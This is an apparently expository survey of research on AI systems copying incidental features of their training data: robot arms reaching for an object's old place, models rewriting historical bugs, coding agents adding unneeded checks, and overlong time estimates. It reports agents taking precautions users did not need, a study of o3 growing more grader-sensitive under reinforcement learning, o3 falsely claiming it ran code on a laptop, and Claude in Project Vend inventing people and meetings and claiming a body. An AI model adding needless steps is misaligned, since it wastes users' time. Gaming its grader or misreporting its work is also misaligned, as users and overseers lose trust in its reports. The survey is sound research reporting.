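Suppose, in a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, that positive values point to the object and negative values to its old place. If v is −2, v_g is +1 and v_d is −3, the arm would normally head for the old place. The corrected value is −2 + 5 + 3 = 6, which sends the arm to the object.

Across all ten Object tasks with moved targets, π0.5 reached the object in 22.0% of episodes without the correction and 52.6% with it. Task completion rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The correction led to 153 more reaches, and every episode that reached the object without it also did so with it. On tasks and starting positions that the researchers had not used to choose the two weights, reaches rose from 18.2% to 42.5%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. With the same procedure, π0 reached the object in only 6 of 500 episodes and completed no tasks, as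 one would expect if the information is missing.

Strengthening the effect of the whole instruction worked less well because it also strengthened the memory of the old place. With an earlier method that did this, reaches for the alphabet soup fell from 21 of 50 to 5 of 50.

Override does not explain every failure in π0.5. For objects moved more than 30 centimetres, the correction raised the reach rate from 24% to 50%. Replacing the model's own grounding signal with a push towards the object's true position raised it to 81%. At long range, then, the model's signal was often too weak even with the shortcut suppressed.

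### Demonstrations that separate the object from its place

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified what the model π0.5 did in 381 episodes with altered scenes or instructions. It carried out a familiar behaviour in 69% of them, and its movement lost all structure in only 4%. The arm followed a target that the researchers had shifted by 10 centimetres, so the model was not simply replaying recorded positions. But when they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm tracked the wrong object to its new position in all nine trials. The model was using vision to adjust the details of its movement after it had already got the target wrong.

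Adding more of the same demonstrations did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues increased the training set from a quarter of the original data to all of it, success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks. They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement because the scene had changed, and trained on each matching pair together. Success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations for each method, success at unfamiliar positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

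The difference between paired scenes also has to be visible. In one early version, the researchers mirrored each scene from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The model had to choose between two movements without a clear cue, and its success on the original Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

The demonstrator can also indicate which objects matter. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns to fetch a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to go to the spot beside the bowl, and then fail when somebody takes the bowl away. In the paper's method, the teacher attaches markers to the relevant objects and describes the task aloud during the demonstrations. The robot learns from these cues which parts of the image to use, and no longer needs them after training. Given the same teaching time,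 users trained more capable robots this way than with demonstrations alone.

Changed scenes remain difficult for current systems. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 robot policies on a broad set of alterations made before the task began, including changes to the objects, the camera and the robot. Average success ranged from 33.9% to 71.2%, compared with 63.8% to 98.5% on the original tasks.

### The operator's pace

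Demonstrations also record how fast the demonstrator worked. People often give them by controlling the robot remotely, and they work more slowly and hesitantly that way than with their own hands. *SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that with one widely used remote-control system, it takes more than 15 seconds to cut a piece of tape and stick it to a box, and more than 22 seconds to put a shoe on a foot. People do either task by hand in under 5 seconds. Policies trained on such recordings inherit the slower pace.

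In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how fast people move along a given path, using both remote-controlled demonstrations and ones made with a hand-held gripper. They then kept the path of each remote-controlled demonstration but replaced its timing with the model's prediction for a hand-held gripper. The median speed-up was 1.57 times near grasps and releases, compared with 1.28 times between them. Much of the time saved was therefore hesitation around the object.

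They trained π0.5 on the retimed demonstrations and tested it on 120 simulated tasks. At about 2.4 times the original speed, it succeeded in 60.8% of episodes, compared with 53.0% for the policy with the original timing sped up uniformly by about the same amount.

People also differ in pace when they use the same equipment. Moon and colleagues collected 412 demonstrations of a cup-stacking task with a hand-held gripper and retimed them all to the pace of the fastest quarter. On a real robot, successful runs took an average of 6.02 seconds with the policy trained on the original demonstrations and 3.50 seconds with the one trained on the retimed demonstrations. Both policies succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, so the slower pace was evidently unnecessary. A policy trained only on the fastest quarter succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, though it had just 98 demonstrations. Slow demonstrations can therefore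 still teach the movement after their timing is changed.

Some slowness does have a purpose, as *EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) shows with two tasks. The researchers filmed people doing each task by hand, divided the films and the robot demonstrations into matching phases, and sped up each robot phase according to the human timing. In the first task, straightening a rope, a fast swing helps. The average time for a successful run fell from 14.76 to 5.60 seconds, and success rose from 60% to 80%. The second task was to move a block with a tower of smaller blocks on top. Here the method made the robot only 1.12 times faster, but success rose from 55% to 85%. Speeding up the whole block movement fourfold instead reduced success to 25%.

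Most of the operator's slowness was therefore unnecessary for the rope, but much of it was needed for the block. The success rates are rough because each method had only 20 trials per task. The method also compared frame counts, and the human films had about twice as many frames per second as the robot recordings. The target pace for the retimed phases was therefore roughly half the human pace, so the results do not show that the human pace was right for the robot.

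Reinforcement learning can find a suitable speed without a faster demonstrator. Yuan and colleagues kept an imitation-trained policy for the movements and added a second policy that chose how fast to carry them out. They rewarded the second policy for completing the task and for speed. Across six tasks, three of them on real robots, execution became more than 2.4 times faster, with success rates that they call adequate. In an almond-pouring task, the robot quickly opened the container and picked up the can, slowed down to pour, and then sped up again. When the researchers removed the direct reward for speed, training became unstable.

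### Goals and movements

A robot that copied only the purpose of a demonstration would adjust where and how fast it moved to suit its own situation. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how well robots do this, using videos of people doing tasks. At the first of four levels, the robot's scene matches the video and the same movement will work. At the second, the objects are in different places. At the third, they are different objects of the same kind, such as loose tea instead of a tea bag. At the fourth, the robot must achieve the same purpose with a different kind of object, such as by mixing matcha powder when there is no tea to steep.

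Four models were trained first on a large set of paired human and robot recordings, then on ten robot demonstrations of each new task. Human judges rated 42% of attempts on a real robot successful at each of the first two levels, 39% at the third and 29% at the fourth. XSkill, the best model over the first three levels, fell from 56% at the third to 29% at the fourth.

These figures measure how often the robots succeeded as the scene departed from the video, not how often they copied a movement at the expense of its goal. In a failed attempt, a robot might have repeated the demonstrated movement, followed a sensible plan with a poor grasp, or done something else. The fourth level may also require physically harder actions. Still, the equal results at the first two levels are evidence against simple replay, since the demonstrated movement would miss the rearranged objects. A direct test would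 require scenes in which copying the movement and pursuing the goal lead the arm to different places, with a record of where it goes, as in the swapped-object test.

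## Generated code that repeats programmers' bugs and unneeded precautions

Language models learn to program largely from public code, which contains programmers' mistakes. Code that works well enough to stay in use for years can still contain bugs, which are incidental to its success. Public code also contains precautions, many of which would be unnecessary in a program the model writes for someone else. Models reproduce both bugs and precautions, but the evidence that they do so by copying is much stronger for bugs.

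### Bugs that models write again

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, give an example from a Java program that handles two shapes, p1 and p2. At one point the program needs an object that steps along the outline of p2, but a programmer typed p1:

```
iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);   // bug
iterator2 = p2.getPathIterator(null);   // fix
```

The project's programmers later corrected the line. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the preceding code and asked it to continue, the model wrote p1 again.

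The researchers ran the same test on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects and their fixes. They gave seven models each file up to the buggy line, then compared the next line each model wrote with the bug and the fix. On average, a model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the fix and 149 that matched or resembled the bug, while the rest resembled neither. The models did better on ordinary lines with a similar structure. GPT-4 reproduced 29.85% of those lines exactly, but it wrote the exact fix for only 12.27% of the bug-prone lines.

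Guo and colleagues report that 44.44% of the buggy lines the models generated were identical to the historical bug, though their detailed counts come to 415 of 1,043, or about 40%. GPT-4o had the highest share, at 152 of 184, but it also reproduced the exact fix 151 times. The seven models together matched the fix more often than the bug, by 495 to 415. A model that has memorized a project's history can reproduce either version. The other 628 buggy lines are weaker evidence of error, because the researchers classified them by textual similarity and did not run them.

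An identical bug suggests copying, but a model could also make the same slip independently, since p1 and p2 are easy to confuse. To distinguish copying from coincidence, researchers need to know whether the bug was in the training data. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) estimated whether it was for each of 16,899 single-statement bugs in Java projects. They chose small open models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, that had learned to program mainly from the Stack v2, a public collection of 68 terabytes of code.

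To search the collection quickly, the researchers used a 90-gigabyte index that others had built by dividing each file into consecutive 50-character stretches and storing a fingerprint of each. Any passage of at least 99 characters from the collection contains at least one full stretch. Most single statements are shorter than that, so the researchers added surrounding code on both sides before looking them up. The index reports a false match about once in a thousand searches. The added code is probably a larger source of error, because the matching stretch may not include the characters that distinguish the bug from the fix.

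The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two versions. The table gives the share of pairs in which the fix had the higher average probability per token (geometric mean).

| Versions in the training data | Share of all pairs | StarCoder2-7B prefers the fix | Mellum-4B prefers the fix | SmolLM3 prefers the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 14% | 62% | 64% | 54% |
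| Neither | 67% | 57% | 57% | 56% |
| Both | 13% | 51% | 51% | 49% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 44% | 47% | 44% |

All three models preferred the fix more often when they had seen only the fix than when they had seen only the bug, which is good evidence that they copy specific bugs. The effect depends on the kind of bug. When the error was a wrong number, Mellum-4B preferred the fix by 87 pairs to 31 if it had seen only the fix, and the bug by 102 to 56 if it had seen only the bug. When the error was a wrong operator, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, the models preferred the fix whichever version they had seen. This may be because the surrounding code often shows which operator a calculation needs but seldom shows which number is correct.

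When the models had to write the line, they tended to reproduce the bug rather than the fix. Al-Kaswan and colleagues collected five continuations for each pair of buggy and fixed lines and counted only exact matches. In every row of their table, models produced only the bug for more pairs than they produced only the fix. This tendency was strongest where the model had seen only the bug, and seeing only the fix did little to reduce it. Models had seen only the fix twice as often as they had seen only the bug, so the number of copies of each version does not by itself explain the tendency.

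It was also present in the two-thirds of pairs where the model had seen neither version, so copying a specific line cannot fully explain it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the bugs look natural. They resemble ordinary code closely enough to have got past tests and perhaps a reviewer. The dataset also contains only places where a programmer made a mistake, so a model that predicts programmers' code well will tend to make the same mistakes.

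Reward is an unlikely cause of repeated bugs, because a score that depends on passing tests would discourage them. The version of SmolLM3 in the study had not been trained to follow instructions, yet it showed the same tendency. However, both studies asked models to complete code that they could not run. Current systems can run their code and repair what fails, so these results do not show how many old bugs remain in their finished work.

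### Precautions against failures that cannot happen

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take precautions that the available evidence shows are unnecessary. The benchmark applies the paired test to 200 programming tasks, and its measure of "evidence responsiveness" is the same as R.

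They began with 18,922 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents for ordinary work. After automatic screening, two experts agreed on 5,574 passages in which an agent had guarded against a risk more than the evidence warranted. They sorted these into 44 recurring situations and built the tasks around them, using 50 open-source projects.

Each task has two versions that differ in one fact. In one task, the agent must replace two expressions with int.bit_count(), which was added in Python 3.10. In the first version, the project supports only Python 3.10 or later, so a check for older releases or a fallback in case the function is missing would be useless. In the second version, a note in the file explains that another tool, still built for Python 3.8, uses a copy of the code. The same two-line change passes the tests in both versions.

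In the benchmark, the deciding fact is always a statement about the world, not an order. For example, a request may include the fact that a version number is final, but not an instruction to skip a confirmation. Some statements come close to orders, such as one that running a particular test file "is all that is needed".

Luo and colleagues tested four Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, and four GPT models in Codex, OpenAI's agent program. Each model attempted both versions of every task three times, for 9,600 runs in total. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eight models, then judged whether each run contained a precaution that the deciding fact would make unnecessary. It agreed with human experts on 96.5% of 200 runs from tasks not used for its examples. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged 3,200 of the same runs, each model's rate of unneeded precautions changed by at most 2.5 percentage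 points.

| Model | Precaution taken, fact absent | Precaution taken, fact present | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.7% | 58.7% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.5% | 22.2% | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 11.2% | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.3% | 17.7% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 21.0% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.7% | 18.2% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.0% | 19.2% | 0.53 |
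| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 25.5% | 0.44 |
| All runs | 48.4% | 24.2% | 0.50 |

Every model took fewer of these precautions when the fact made them unnecessary, so none was simply repeating a fixed routine. But the pooled rate fell only by half. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of unneeded precautions partly because it took few precautions overall, while Haiku 4.5 adjusted most to the evidence. The rates are probably higher than in everyday programming because the researchers built the tasks around situations where agents had already taken too many precautions.

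The benchmark covers four reasons why an agent need not do more, which come from the standard ways of handling risk in software projects. The response to the evidence differed greatly between them:

| Reason no further precaution is needed | Example of the deciding fact | Rate, fact absent | Rate, fact present | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot happen | The project supports only recent versions of Python | 39.2% | 30.2% | 0.23 |
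| Somebody or something else is responsible | An automatic service runs all the tests on every proposed change | 21.8% | 20.9% | 0.04 |
| The user has limited the checking | One named test file is enough | 78.5% | 26.4% | 0.66 |
| The user has accepted the risk | The version number is final | 54.0% | 19.3% | 0.64 |

The models ran checks about as often when another mechanism was already performing them as when none was, and the difference was well within chance. Three of the eight models, including GPT-5.5, ran them more often when another mechanism already did. One possible reason is that the file that sets up automatic testing also lists the tests, and reading the list may prompt an agent to run them.

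Agents responded much more to a user's decision than to a fact about the project, which may reflect where they found the information. The user's limits and decisions were in the request, while most of the other facts were in the project's files, where an agent could overlook them or give them less weight. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two explanations would require tasks that put the same fact in both places. Until someone runs that comparison, the low R in the first two rows is only weak evidence that agents don't understand when a failure is impossible.

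Ordinary tests would reveal almost none of these unneeded precautions. Of the runs that contained one, 92.7% completed the task, close to the average of about 94% for all runs in which the deciding fact was present. More capable models were not reliably better at avoiding them. Opus 5 completed 95.8% of its tasks, more than any model except GPT-5.6 Sol, but had by far the highest rate of unneeded precautions.

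The precautions can still make an agent slower and its answer less useful. In one task, GPT-5.6 Terra had to report whether a project's tests were passing. When the user named a single test file as sufficient, the agent ran it and reported 69 passes after about 10 seconds. When the user named no file, the agent chose the project's broadest test command, which took about 45 seconds and failed with 86 errors because an optional package was missing. That answer was less useful to the user. The broader check illustrates the drawbacks of an extra check, but it did not count as unneeded because nothing in that version of the task ruled it out.

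To find out whether unneeded precautions bother programmers, Luo and colleagues asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 runs that had completed the task. Half contained such precautions. The developers gave those runs an average satisfaction score of 2.58 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the others, and would have accepted the work unchanged in 38% of them, compared with 78% of the others. Even small additions, such as one or two extra lines or one quick check, lowered the average score to 3.05.

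The developers didn't know which model had done the work or how the judge had classified it. But the record they read included the deciding fact, and the rating scale required them to consider wasted time and hard-to-maintain code. The difference could be smaller in ordinary reviews, where people may miss that fact or approve code because it looks careful.

### Stand-ins for real components

Programmers often test one part of a program with mocks, which are stand-ins for the parts it depends on. A test of a weather program, for instance, might replace the online forecast service with a few lines of code that always report rain. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that uses them may keep passing after the real service has changed. If the real component is fast, reliable and available, a mock doesn't serve its usual purpose and is an incidental feature of the test.

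In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes to a project) from 2025. They used the author and co-author names on each commit to identify 48,563 made by coding agents. Among commits that added or changed tests, 36% of those by agents introduced mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

Part of this gap comes from differences in the projects agents work in. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the typical figures were 36% for agents and 28% for other authors. In projects with 10 to 49, they were 27% and 24%, a difference Hora and Robbes consider negligible. Some of the other authors' commits probably contain AI-written code too, since a programmer can paste in a model's output without crediting it.

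The study did not determine whether any particular mock was needed, so it does not show that agents use too many. Agents may need more mocks because they write more tests for new code or work on machines that cannot reach the real database. A paired experiment could give an agent the same testing task with and without a usable real component and count the mocks in each case. Within busy projects, agents still used mocks at a higher rate than programmers did, so something besides copying those programmers' habits may encourage mocks. Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically.

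### Human examples or reward

Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, joked on social media that reinforcement learning had left language models "mortally terrified of exceptions". An exception signals that something has gone wrong and stops a program unless other code catches it. He called for better rewards when exceptions occur, and gave as an example a function for dividing two numbers with a comical excess of precautions. His explanation is a conjecture, and the post included no measurements, but it is plausible.

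Suppose a model earns one point for each program that passes all its tests, and 90 of every 100 programs pass. If every program also caught all exceptions and returned a default value, one more would pass and the results for the other 99 would not change. The average score would rise from 0.90 to 0.91, so training would make this precaution more likely. If the score does not penalize extra code, training puts little pressure on the model to learn which program needed the precaution, and the model may add it to all 100. A precaution that was rare in human code could therefore become common in the model's code.

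If the habit of adding unneeded precautions comes from human examples, a model trained only to predict text should already have it, and the precautions should appear about as often as in the code it learned from. If the habit comes from reward, it should become more common during reinforcement learning. The most direct test would be to count unneeded precautions at successive stages of one model's training, using the same pairs of tasks. A model that only predicts text is hard to run as an agent, so the early counts might have to come from simpler tasks, such as completing a half-written function.

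A human baseline would also help, because the developers in *ParanoiaEval* rated the agents' work but did not attempt the tasks themselves. Ordinary imitation would be enough to explain the agents' rate if programmers also guarded against impossible failures in about 30% of cases, but not if they did so in 5%.

Another way to separate the explanations is to compare precautions that can affect test results with ones that cannot. A reward based only on tests could make models catch exceptions more often, because catching an exception can turn a failure into a pass. The same reward should not make useless backups more common, since they do not change any test result. A rise in both would suggest that people or models grading the work also give higher scores to code that looks careful.

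Researchers could also train two copies of a model and penalize unnecessary code in only one. Comparing them would show whether the penalty reduces the habit of writing such code, but not where the habit came from, because a penalty can remove a habit even if the model learned it from people.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison across training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, studied copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained each copy further on invented documents about the preferences of its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. One version of the documents claimed that the grader favoured a certain coding style while users or developers favoured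 the opposite, and the other version reversed these preferences. The difference in the resulting code showed how strongly these claims about the grader influenced what the model wrote.

The results are averages over 14 coding evaluations and three style choices, one of which was whether to write defensive code. The grader's influence tended to grow over the run. When the documents instead described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the effect changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore made the model's coding style more dependent on what it expected the grader to reward.

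This makes Karpathy's explanation more credible, since a model that expects graders to reward caution would write more cautious code. But a model with the same sensitivity would take fewer precautions if it expected graders to dislike them. Højmark and colleagues measured how the models responded to the invented documents. They did not measure how many unneeded precautions the models took without those documents, and the average combines defensive coding with two unrelated matters of style.

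Differences between models also suggest that human code is not the only influence, since the models probably learned from much of the same public code. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), an evaluation of generated scripts for construction safety, basic error handling appeared in 3.3% of scripts by GPT-4o-mini, 21.3% by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.3% by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *ParanoiaEval*, Opus 5 took unneeded precautions five times as often as Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent program. These differences can't be attributed to reinforcement learning specifically, because the models also differ in size and in other parts of their training.

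Some of the behaviour has no obvious source in public code. Finished files seldom record how many times a programmer reran a test or asked a colleague to confirm a decision, so a model could not learn from them how often to do either. It might learn this from recorded demonstrations of people at work, or from a reward for avoiding mistakes. Version checks, backups and mocks, by contrast, are common in human code, and models very likely learned to write them by imitation. How often agents use them probably depends more on later training, though nobody can be confident of that without counts from before and after that training.

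## Plans and reports that assume a human worker

A programmer who asks a coding agent to plan a new feature may get a schedule with a week each for the database, the server code and testing. If told to go ahead, the agent may finish all three in 15 minutes. The schedule looks like one a software team would write, and it could be about right for a team. The weeks are an incidental feature, because human teams put them in their schedules to allow for the speed at which people work.

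Anthropic has tried to suppress such schedules. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a published copy of the instructions Claude Code gives its model, tells the model to plan without time estimates and never to suggest that something "will take 2-3 weeks". Forecasts whose accuracy has been measured are usually much closer to the truth than these schedules, though most are still too long.

### How far the forecasts miss

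In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a haiku or finding a memory leak, and then timed them. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5 overestimated by a factor of about seven and GPT-4o by a factor of about four. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, usually underestimated. Their median estimates were 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and neither model's estimates correlated significantly with the actual durations.

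Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task that looked harder was meant to be the quicker one. For example, the beginner's programming exercise FizzBuzz took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, which looks trivial, took 20.3. GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of the 11 pairs (18%), which suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty. But the evidence is thin, because the other three models got five or six pairs right, about as many as they would by guessing, and some pairs were almost tied. In one pair, the harder-looking task was quicker in most of six timed runs, but its recorded time was 3.85 seconds, against 3.72 for the easier-looking one.

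In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer agents on longer work. Their 222 tasks came from 18 benchmarks and ranged from exam questions to research projects. They asked each agent how many minutes a task would take, then timed the agent doing it in a separate run with no time limit. The three agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, both in Codex, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

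| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Share of forecasts too long | Average ratio of forecast to runtime | Typical miss, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 | 3.8× |

The last two columns show the average ratio and the typical miss, which can differ widely. If an agent forecasts double the true time for one task and half the true time for another, its average ratio is 1, because these averages are geometric and √(2 × ½) = 1, but its typical miss is a factor of 2. Fable 5.1 and Astra have only a modest bias towards long forecasts, about 30% and 40%, and most of their error is scatter in both directions. Sol's forecasts are consistently too long.

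To find out whether the forecasts followed the length of the task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

log(forecast) = α + β log(runtime)

A β of 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion to runtime, and a β of 0 means that they do not vary with it. The fitted values were 0.89 for both Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, so all three agents distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well.

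Slightly older models did not. In a preliminary study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation. Both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of the programs, with β at 0.24 and 0.19 respectively. Opus 4.8 looked accurate because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5 gave similar forecasts, but its runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so the forecasts were about four times too long. The tasks were all of one kind, which may have made differences in length harder to predict than in the full benchmark.

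### Whose time the forecast describes

Fable 5 and Sol gave different time estimates depending on who would do the work, which suggests that they don't simply repeat human durations. In another preliminary study, with 4,100 fresh sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the two models how long tasks would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times. Changing "complete" to "finish" in the question moved the estimates by only 11% and 7%, respectively.

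The gap between the forecasts for an AI and for a person was sometimes very large. Fable 5 forecast that rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, would take it 8 hours and would take a person 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

These results rule out simple copying of human completion times, but they are compatible with a partial human prior, in which a model starts from how long people take and then adjusts. Neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but both predicted that they would be about ten times faster on long ones. The forecasts were also least accurate on short tasks, where they were too long, as one would expect if the models adjusted too little for those tasks.

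Suppose a hypothetical exam question takes a person ten minutes and a model one minute. A model that claims to be no faster than a person would forecast ten minutes, which is ten times too long. If writing a program takes a person 50 hours and the model four, dividing the human time by ten gives a forecast of five hours, which is only 25% too long.

The pattern has other possible causes. The prompt asked for a number of minutes, which may encourage answers that are too large for tasks that take seconds. The experiment also did not compare the estimates with measured human times, so it cannot show whether the models discounted a human figure or made an independent guess that was too high. The estimates did reflect some information about the strengths of AI agents, since both models predicted that a human expert would be faster on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks.

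The difference between "you" and "a human professional" also suggests why schedules run to weeks when the average bias in the newest agents is only 30% or 40%, enough to turn 15 minutes into about 20. A request for a project plan often doesn't specify who will do the work, and most published project plans were for human teams, so the agent may be giving a reasonable estimate for the wrong worker. Researchers could test this by requesting the same plan twice, once for a human team and once for the agent itself, and counting how often each schedule runs to weeks. Schedules that still ran to weeks when the agent was the worker would be much stronger evidence of cargo-cult imitation than an overlong answer to an ambiguous request.

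### A model without a clock

Garikaparthi emphasizes a different cause, which is that models cannot measure how fast they generate text or how much time passes while they do it. They learn from training how long tasks take people, and a prompt can give them the current time. But the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one computer and 20 on another, and the text does not show which computer is running the model.

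Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's other experiments support the claim that models have no internal sense of elapsed time. The researchers asked the three agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. With the full session record, Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07, because the record contained file dates, durations of tool calls and other clues. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and those of Fable 5.1 and Astra rose to about 2.6.

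A model might also lack information about its own speed because it has little information about itself in particular. Across nine evaluations, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour were mostly descriptions of AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the answers more favourable but no more specific to the model. The evaluations did not cover speed, but a forecast for "you" may similarly describe a generic assistant. In the preliminary study, Fable 5 and Sol forecast that they would be only slightly faster than "a frontier AI agent".

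The lack of a clock would explain large errors in a model's time estimates, but not their direction. If the model bases its estimates on how long people take, it should overestimate the time for tasks it does faster than people and underestimate the time for tasks it does more slowly. The forecasts were mostly too long, which suggests some human influence, although estimates learned from slower AI systems would also tend to be too long.

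Both explanations predict that a forecast will depend on the task's description and not on how the model is run, which is roughly what Garikaparthi found. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5's median estimate was 7.8 times the true duration. At high effort, the ratio fell to 3.8, mainly because the work took longer. Qwen3-8B produced three to five times as many tokens when it reasoned before answering, but its estimates did not allow for the extra time, and the median fell from 0.78 to 0.59 times the true duration.

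The models also gave similar guesses for how long they had spent on work they had just finished. GPT-4o guessed about 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8, GPT-5 guessed about 32 for tasks that had taken about 19, and OLMo3-7B guessed about 30 for tasks that had taken about 27. OLMo3-7B was probably closest by luck, since its forecasts before the tasks had no correlation with the actual times.

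The two explanations are compatible, since a model that cannot time itself has to rely on what it has read, and most writing about how long work takes is about people. Telling a model its speed should correct the forecasts if missing information is the only problem, but some overestimate should remain if the time a human would take also biases the answer.

Garikaparthi tried something close to this by telling GPT-5 how far off its estimate was on one task. Its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 on the first five tasks to 2.3 on five others. However, the second set of tasks may have been easier to forecast, and errors of two to four times remained on individual tasks. A cleaner experiment would give the same tasks to one model at two serving speeds, with and without telling it the speed. Researchers could also choose tasks that are quick for people and slow for agents, and compare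 the forecasts with measured times for both.

A clock does help an agent that is already working decide when to stop, but it doesn't help the agent predict how long a task will take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a set period, Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. Yet its forecasts of how long the same set of tasks would take were typically off by a factor of 2.9.

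### What a wrong estimate does to a plan

An agent that overestimates its own working time may recommend the worse of two options. Suppose an agent can either patch or redesign a slow program. Over the next year, the patch would save users 5 hours of waiting, and the redesign would save them 40. The agent estimates two hours for the patch and three working weeks, or 120 hours, for the redesign. By that estimate, the redesign would take more time than it saves, so the agent recommends the patch. If the redesign would take only half an hour, the recommendation is wrong, but a user who sees only "three weeks" has little reason to question the recommendation.

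An agent that exaggerates every duration by the same factor can still tell which option is quicker, but it can misjudge how each one compares with a deadline, budget or benefit that it has estimated correctly. If the factor varies between tasks, the agent can also get their order wrong. Large jobs are most at risk of these errors if the agent answers with human time, because Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that models' estimates for people exceeded their estimates for themselves by the largest factor on long tasks.

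An overestimate can also lead an agent to stop early and ask whether it should begin the next "week" of work, even though finishing it would take less time than waiting for the answer. How often this happens is unknown. Both studies measured forecasts, not the decisions agents base on them.

A plan that allows weeks for a project may be justified even if the agent writes the code in minutes, for example when three people have to approve a change or a company releases software once a fortnight. A useful plan would therefore separate the agent's working time from the time people need. To estimate the agent's time, Garikaparthi recommends recording how long similar tasks took and consulting that record instead of asking the model. The record also shows when a new model or faster hardware has made the old figures obsolete.

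### Claims to have a laptop or a blazer

Human writing reflects the writer's possessions and physical abilities as well as human working speed. A programmer who writes "I ran this on my laptop" has a laptop, and a shopkeeper who offers to deliver an order can carry it. A model that reproduces such statements implies things about itself that were true only of the writer.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to have run code on a laptop. The model had no laptop, and in those tests it had no tool for running code either. Imitation is a natural explanation for the laptop, since people often mention the machine they used. The claim to have run the code could also come from habit, if the model had used a code tool during training, or from training that rewarded convincing accounts of checks, much as it may reward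 unneeded precautions in code.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. On 31 March, it described a restocking conversation with a woman named Sarah at Andon Labs, the company's partner in the experiment, but no such person worked there. It then claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in *The Simpsons*, to sign a contract. The next morning, it told customers it would deliver their orders "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

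When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It eventually noticed that the date was 1 April and recorded a meeting, also invented, in which security told it that somebody had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. After that, it stopped claiming to be a person.

The model had been told "You are a digital agent" and that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it. It had the relevant information and did not act on it, like the robot arms that moved to an object's old place despite having information about its current position. However, its instructions also called it the owner of a vending machine and gave it a "home office", so it may have been elaborating on this role with things that people in it usually say. Anthropic reports that it does not know what triggered the episode,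 and notes that the set-up was somewhat deceptive because the messages the model took for email went through the chat service Slack.

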